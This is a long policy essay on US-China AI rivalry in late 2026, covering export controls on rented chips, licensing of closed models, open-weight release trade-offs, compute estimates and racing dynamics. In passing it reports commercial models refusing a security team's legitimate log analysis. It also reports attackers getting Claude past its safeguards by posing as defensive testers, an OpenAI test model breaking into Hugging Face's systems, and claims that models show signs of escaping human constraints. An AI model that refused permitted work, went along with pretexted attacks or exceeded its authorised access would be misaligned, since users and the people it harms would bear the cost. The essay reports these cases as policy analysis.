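A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. A draft also included Norway and South Africa, according to 황. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this provision if the supplier reports their shipments. That gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which now has to wait for a licence.

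### Ways around the limit

Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Tan points out that a Chinese company can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network or spread its work over several providers. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, and BIS already struggles to track physical chips. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customers, though BIS expects it to investigate. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership.

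The rule also exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. These systems often run on the same chips as language models, so an inspector would have to look at ByteDance's software to know whether a cluster was choosing videos or training a chatbot.

Splitting work among unconnected providers is much more useful for inference than for training. A company can send each customer's request to whichever site has capacity, but a training run needs fast links between all its chips, which separate providers rarely have. The limit therefore makes large training runs hard to arrange and restricts the serving of finished models less. BIS seems to have intended this, since the rule's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models.

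Another gap is that Chinese companies have been able to rent chips legally in US data centres. Tan notes that BIS has little power over chips that never leave the country. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent elsewhere because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States. If renting elsewhere becomes difficult, some may accept the risk of surveillance.

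A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote use directly. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the law is needed because existing controls don't clearly reach rented computing. BIS has tried to avoid that problem by regulating the delivery of chips instead of their rental, which gives it more power over operators who want more chips than over those who already have enough.

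### Early effects and the case against

Chinese companies began looking for overseas capacity before the rule came out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people. One of their examples, a large Chinese cloud provider, had only discussed the idea internally.

The first reports of the rule's effects come from SemiAnalysis, which had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 4 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this business may resume once suppliers get licences, so the figure is a better measure of disruption than of lost Chinese computing power.

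SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run more inference abroad. Training in China would increase demand for H200s, but Nvidia stopped shipping them two days before the rule took effect, and Beijing had let in few of those already delivered.

Supporters of the rule argue that a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies makes little sense if those companies can rent them. They add that a company that can rent has less reason to want a licence, which weakens Washington's position in trade talks. Critics of cloud controls reply that the United States can cut off access only once. While Chinese labs rent, they depend on American chips that Washington can withdraw in a crisis, and US agencies may learn something from their activity. Once the rentals end, Chinese labs have more reason to switch to Huawei.

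Tan also warns of retaliation like China's 2025 rare-earth restrictions. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the deadline for existing rentals. The fear that Southeast Asian data centres will turn to Chinese chips seems less urgent, because China doesn't have enough AI chips for itself.

### Models as exports

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It also set chip quotas, which the law firm Perkins Coie puts at 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

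By then the Commerce Department had controlled two models without using that category. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to apply for licences before providing Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, to any foreign person, including foreign citizens in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The paper adds that companies and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

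The letter came soon after Fable 5's release on 9 June. By 18 June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had already published a note on the "Fable precedent". The department's reason was the danger of hacking. Anthropic had said that an early version of its strongest model could find serious security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers without human help. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this ability reportedly prompted the letter.

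That same month, the department authorised some trusted partners to receive the models, according to a law firm's alert that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Fable's general withdrawal lasted less than three months, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by the start of September.

The letter is hard to reconcile with BIS's older position. Wiley notes that BIS had long allowed foreigners to use software on a US server without a licence, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign customers used Fable in much the same way.

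China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the ministry issues a final list, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

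The draft therefore leaves foreigners free to use a Chinese lab's hosted model, which is the kind of access the US letter restricted. It could still affect future open models. A new model is not public until the lab releases it, so the exemption might not cover its first release, and officials could refuse permission then. They could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded.

### What foreign buyers can lose

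A foreign government or company that buys access to a closed model depends on the developer and on the developer's government. The June letter showed that an alliance with the United States offers little protection. After a ban, downloaded weights still work on any suitable machine the user controls.

However, a buyer with its own copy still depends on others for chips and newer models. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3. A Malaysian bank can download K3 freely, but its data centre now needs a US licence to receive more Nvidia chips. The copy also becomes outdated as new models come out, and the Chinese government may stop the release of the next one.

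Most countries cannot build a competitive model instead. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool resources with their neighbours. An access guarantee would help only if the US government signed it too, because Anthropic could not have kept such a promise in June.

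### Safeguards and recall

The permanence of a downloaded model protects criminals as well as foreign buyers. A developer can watch for abuse of a closed model and correct a weakness for all users at once, but it cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies of an open one, even if testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release.

Monitoring has worked at least once. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had passed the operation off as defensive testing, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a few of the intrusions succeeded. The safeguards on a closed model failed too, but Anthropic could see the activity, whereas only the victims could have noticed it if the attackers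 had used a downloaded model.

Safeguards on open models are less effective. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and US test, though it remained well behind the leading US models. Open models are also cheap to run. Commey cites AISI's estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These estimates assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may need more attempts to succeed.

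### A model of who has to wait

Commey asks when keeping a model closed makes people safer. The paper divides the model's potential users into three groups: sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and the many people who defend computer systems. If the developer withholds the model, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders look for substitutes. Both might develop their own model or use a foreign release, and the attackers might also steal the weights.

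Each group finds a substitute after a random wait, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group is still without a substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t), so

expected capability that release adds at time t = usefulness of the model × e^(−rate × t)

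After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Commey sets the model's usefulness at 1.10 for the attackers and 0.95 for the defenders. An open release would then add 0.43 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.47 to the defenders'. Withholding the model would hurt defenders slightly more, because attackers are more likely to get a substitute anyway.

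But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so release gives them nearly its full usefulness. Commey therefore compares policies by their total effect on society:

welfare = discounted sum over time of (benefits − harm) − one-time losses

The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm grows at an increasing rate as attackers gain on defenders, and it also includes opportunistic misuse. The one-time losses represent damage from an irreversible release. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards on open weights, and that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defenders' work 13% less effective.

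| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

*Only the differences in welfare matter, because the units are arbitrary.*

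Giving defenders the model first comes out slightly ahead in the main example, with a delay of 1.72 years before public release. The delay helps only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × delay))

where d is the defenders' rate of deployment and a is the attackers' rate of finding substitutes. With Commey's values of 2.5 and 0.95 per year, it is 72% for the 1.72-year delay. For a delay of 11 days, the time between K3's launch and the release of its weights, it would be only 7%. Even that is generous to Moonshot, which let the public use K3 from the first day.

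Each percentage in the table is the share of settings in which a policy comes out best, not the probability that the policy is right. Commey chose the ranges for the 2,048 settings, and controlled access is best in between 7.7% and 32.3% of settings, depending on how wide those ranges are. The result also depends heavily on the assumed benefits. In every setting, Commey gives more open policies at least as large an everyday benefit as more closed ones. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of cases when the differences in benefit are smallest and in 6.5% when they are largest.

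The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but when a Chinese lab publishes weights, every group can get them on the same day. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests about five months after Mythos came out. From then on, keeping Mythos closed did little to delay anyone with enough hardware to run K3.1 Pro. This weakens only the case for withholding an old model, because opportunistic attackers had nothing comparable to download during those five months.

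### What supporters of open release reply

Supporters of open models argue that regulators should compare a release with what attackers can already get, not with a world without AI. If an equally good model is already available for download, another adds little danger. This argument is strong for a lab that follows others, but it doesn't justify being the first to release a more dangerous kind of model. The danger also still grows if every lab uses the argument to justify a slightly stronger release.

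They also point out that defenders need models without a distant company's restrictions. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model, running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the sensitive records never left the company. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often closed models obstruct defenders this way. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions.

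Meta made a more commercial case for Llama. It said customers could adapt the model, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and that running Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. Many companies do get these benefits, but wider use makes the world safer only if some users fix vulnerabilities faster than others exploit them.

The supporters can cite the June letter as evidence that access to a closed model can disappear. Commey's main example leaves out this risk by assigning no one-time loss to controlled access. In the wider tests, controlled access is best in 25.8% of cases when that loss is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in only 12.7% when it is in the highest quarter. A hospital that uses Fable to find weaknesses in its network would have lost that protection in June, while attackers with downloaded models could have continued.

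## Late 2026: computing power, adoption and the race to AGI

Many American arguments for export controls assume that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States does. Several Chinese companies do have that goal, but the government's main AI programme, AI Plus, instead sets targets for adoption.

### Do both countries want AGI?

The US government's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Fudan University's account of US policy sums up the plan's agenda as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. A country could lead the AI industry in all these ways without building AGI.

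On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI, well beyond AGI, that is far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump's order applies the term to all AI, so a US official who talks about leading in super intelligence may only mean selling more AI than China.

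Chinese leaders care about AI at least as much as about any other technology, but they describe it differently from Americans. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, while Americans interpret every development as a sign of whether AGI is close. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously, though the Chinese phrase can also mean AI with many uses.

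Chinese labs talk much more like American ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was firmly committed to it in a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

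The two countries' researchers also tend to expect different routes to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often expect a sudden acceleration in software, as AI systems build better AI systems. Qian suggests that each side's expectations reflect what it already has. China has a strong robotics industry but few good chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but less manufacturing.

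On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about AI similar to those made in the United States. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't propose slowing down, and it may not signal a change of policy. It also blames "certain countries" and their repeated export controls for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment would need.

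### The autumn talks

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's announcement calls the talks an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts.

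Before the next summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent was more specific. He said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little.

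The agreements could help in an emergency, but none of the published terms limits the size of a training run or the speed of development. Bessent said in the same interview that US labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had announced its limits on rented chips only days before the leaders met.

### Who has the computing power

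The most common unit for comparing computing power is the "H100 equivalent". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory, so it understates how well chips such as the H20 can run trained models.

Most of the available totals come from Epoch AI and describe the end of 2025.

| Owner or user | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
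|---|---|---|
| World | over 15 million | 100% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 10.7 million | 71% |
| OpenAI, mostly rented from cloud companies | 1.7 million | 11% |
| China, counting purchases by mainland customers | about 0.8 million | just over 5% |
| China, including a median estimate of smuggled chips | about 2 million | 13% |

*Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, with a world total of 15 million.*

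The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives the US companies' share. These companies have some chips outside the United States, and they rent many of their chips to other companies.

The Chinese figures are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share of the world's computing power at just over 5%. The higher total follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the smuggling range puts China's total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100 equivalents, or 11% to 20% of the world's. These totals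 exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A newer estimate uses customs records, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, so its average chip was little more than half as fast as the world average. Customs records can miss chips that a buyer later smuggles elsewhere and chips that Huawei has packaged in China. These errors could change China's share by several percentage points, but they are far too small to put China ahead of the United States.

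The absolute numbers are already out of date. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's capacity grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company had 103,000 H100 equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. It used roughly half of its 2025 capacity for research and training and half for serving customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI thus had almost as much computing power as the median estimate for all of China.

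Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of it is probably American, because American companies own most of the chips. There is no equally good total for China, but Alibaba, one of its largest investors, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (then about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate.

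China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centres have much less computing power because their chips are weaker and scarcer. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware but has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1,900 megawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

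### Can a lead of a few months grow?

People who think computing power will decide who builds AGI first usually argue that more of it produces better models, which can do part of the work of AI research. The company with the best models would then improve them faster than its competitors, so a lead of a few months would grow until nobody could close it.

More computing power does produce better models, but US models are not as far ahead as the totals would suggest. If both countries' capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the United States has 7.2 times as much (72% compared with 10%), China will reach today's US level after

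log 7.2 ÷ log 3.3 = 1.65 years

or about 20 months. That is close to the two years that leading Chinese AI founders estimate for their own shortage of computing power. But the best Chinese models trail the best public US models by only a few months on most general tests, so Chinese labs must be making up for much of their disadvantage in other ways.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, yet expects it to lead by only three to six months, because the lead depends on how much computing power goes into a single project. By its estimates, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. American companies compete with one another and use many of their chips for other things. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips, China could catch up or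 even take the lead. So far, Chinese labs train their models separately.

The best evidence that models speed up research comes from OpenAI. It reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. If AI does a share of all research work and takes no time over it, then

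speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work done by AI)

A share of 46% would make research 1.85 times as fast as without AI, and 23% would make it 1.30 times as fast. Suppose the leading lab stays at the first speed for a year, while a competitor with models seven months older stays at the second. The leader would make as much progress as in 22 months without AI, and the competitor as much as in 16. The leader's advantage would grow by more than six months at the pace of research without AI, or about three and a half months at its own new pace, even though neither lab's research was fully automated.

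The 46% figure covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over, and people still have to find and fix the failures, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. They might also do best at work that wasn't slowing the researchers down.

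Experiments are another bottleneck, because an agent that designs one in a minute still has to wait for chips to run it. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments, the same success rates would make research only 1.30 and 1.13 times as fast. The leader would then gain about two months in a year instead of more than six. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow all labs, but Chinese labs more, so it weakens the argument for a runaway lead but still leaves the US with an advantage.

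Competitors can also copy. The Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers", according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed. They expect to build on American work on the hard problems of safety and security as well as on the models themselves. Commey's model of how long a competitor has to wait for a comparable AI includes several routes, such as independent development, theft and distillation. If each has a constant chance of success and they are independent,

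average wait = 1 ÷ (sum of the rates of all routes)

A lab that would take an average of a year to reproduce an advance by itself, and an average of a year to get it through leaks, would wait only six months on average with both routes open. If the leader stopped every leak, the average wait would rise to a year, but the lab would still reproduce the advance. To keep pulling ahead, the leader has to speed up its research faster than competitors can learn from it.

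There is little public evidence so far of a growing US lead. On most measures, Chinese open models were no further behind the best US models at the end of 2026 than in early 2025, though private US models could be further ahead. OpenAI's figures also doubled only between March and October, so a growing lead might not have shown up yet. If US labs stop releasing their best models, competitors will be unable to train on their outputs and will learn later which ideas work. That would make a lead more likely to grow and harder for outsiders to notice.

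The argument also depends on a technical lead turning into lasting power over other countries. Bessent has said that losing AI to China would end the contest, because a superintelligent AI could disable American cyber and nuclear defences. Sheehan reports that specialists in nuclear security find this hard to believe. A country can therefore reach AGI first and still be unable to dictate to its rival, especially if the rival follows within a few months and already has nuclear weapons.

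This argument supports the American approach of concentrating computing power, keeping the best models closed and denying China chips. It also gives Washington a reason to care about short delays, since a month could matter a great deal if research is about to accelerate.

### Does the inventor or the best adopter win?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reached a different view of technology and power by studying past industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country stronger only once many industries have reorganised around it, which usually takes decades. By then other countries know about the invention too, so the country that spreads it most widely across its own industries gains the most.

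Ding thinks countries differ mainly in their skills. Brilliant scientists help a country invent things, but adoption depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a shoe factory or a railway. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. In Ding's account, this was largely because it trained many mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its industries. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it fell behind in using computers across the rest of its economy.

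AI has many of the features that Ding describes. It is useful in almost every industry, and its economic benefits lag behind its abilities. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao cites United Nations reports that productivity gains remain concentrated among data-centre operators and software developers, with little improvement in other industries. If this slow spread lasts twenty years, a six-month lead in inventing AGI will be only 2.5% of that time, and good management or training could easily outweigh it.

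AGI could be different because it might do much of the work of adoption itself. Factories need engineers to start using electricity, and in Ding's theory a shortage of engineers slows adoption. An AI that could do most intellectual work could study a factory's records, write the software and train the staff, so the number of skilled people in a country would matter much less. If AGI spread through an economy in two years instead of twenty, a six-month lead would cover a quarter of that time.

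Even AGI would face obstacles that intelligence can't quickly remove. It would need chips and memory to run on, and factories would still have to install new machines. Hospitals and governments may take years to decide how far to trust it. China's strength in manufacturing and robotics could help it more in deploying AGI than in inventing it, while the American advantage in chips would let the United States run more copies. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for technology that still needs skilled people to adapt it, and weaker for software work, where an AI could often carry out its own plans.

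The theory supports the approach behind AI Plus, but it doesn't predict that China will win. Ding argued in a 2023 paper that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at inventing new technology than at spreading it. Official Chinese statistics on AI use haven't shown that this has changed, because they mostly count users, tokens and factories rather than results. The United States can also pursue adoption, and would benefit for the same reasons.

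### What open release does to a leader's advantage

If the leading lab published the weights of its best model, its competitors could use it the same day, but the lab would still have more chips. A country with seven times as much computing power could run about seven times as many copies of the same AI researcher, so open release would remove a lead in models without making the two countries' research equally fast.

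The labs that publish weights are mostly followers. Their releases shorten the time a US company can charge a high price for an ability that nobody else offers. This could eventually leave the company with less money for chips, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could lose ground to a cheaper, open alternative. US labs also benefit from the releases, because they can study the Chinese designs.

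Open models help most with adoption, which makes them more valuable if Ding is right. But an American manufacturer can download Kimi K3 as easily as a Chinese manufacturer can, so China gains relative to the United States only if its own companies make better use of open models or foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that US policymakers are debating how to promote American AI abroad and whether to restrict open Chinese models at home. Restrictions would protect US labs' revenue but could slow AI adoption by other American companies.

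### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) considers such rhetoric worrying because both countries share extreme risks. Critics of the race framing think it encourages labs to take those risks, because a lab that expects to lose everything by coming second will skip tests that might delay it by a month.

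In an invented example, two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or hurry. Winning is worth 1 to a country, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one hurries and 20% if both do. A country that hurries alone has a 90% chance of winning, and if both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance. The example still needs a value for coming second.

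| Choices | Value to the first country if second place is worth 0.2 | Value if second place is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| First hurries, second is careful | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| First is careful, second hurries | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Both hurry | 0.48 | 0.72 |

If second place is almost as bad as a catastrophe, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had been careful. If second place is tolerable, each country does best by being careful, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The physical danger of the technology is the same in both cases, so the belief that losing would be a disaster is enough to make both countries hurry.

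But even in the second column, a country should hurry if it expects the other to. Thompson often hears a similar argument from people concerned about AI safety, who believe America needs to slow down but can't because China won't. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation for international talks on AI safety, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that other countries have little reason to slow down if either power refuses limits. Miailhe cites leading AI researchers' estimates of a 20% risk of disaster, whereas aviation and the drug industry accept only risks far below 1%. The 20% is a judgement rather than a measurement, but even a much smaller risk would be unacceptable in those industries.

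*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, used a mathematical model to show that teams can take more risks when they know how close their competitors are. A lab that sees a rival two months behind may cut safety tests, when it might have been more cautious without that information. Frequent public comparisons of US and Chinese models could have this effect. It is more useful to know that a competitor is keeping an agreement to slow down, and that requires inspections.

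Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly and share everything except their model weights. Open release would complicate this, because anyone who downloaded a strong model could keep training it outside the agreement. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large clusters of chips as well as a few companies. An international agreement on computing power would be easier to enforce while three companies make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory.

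Supporters of American leadership reply that a lead can itself make AI safer. A lab that is a year ahead can spend six months on tests and still finish first, which a lab only two weeks ahead can't do. This is a good argument for a large lead, but only if the leader uses the time for safety. Trump resisted guardrails in September on the grounds that they might make the United States lose its lead, which suggests that he would rather preserve the lead than use it for safety.

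The research organisation RAND proposes a strategy between racing and an immediate slowdown, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The strategy starts from uncertainty about how superintelligence will arrive. RAND recommends that the United States invest in safety research, emergency plans and technology for checking compliance with future agreements, while trying to secure an advantage over other countries. The autumn talks produced an alert channel but no way to check whether either country was keeping to a limit. Without a way to check, neither government could safely agree to slow down, even if both wanted to.
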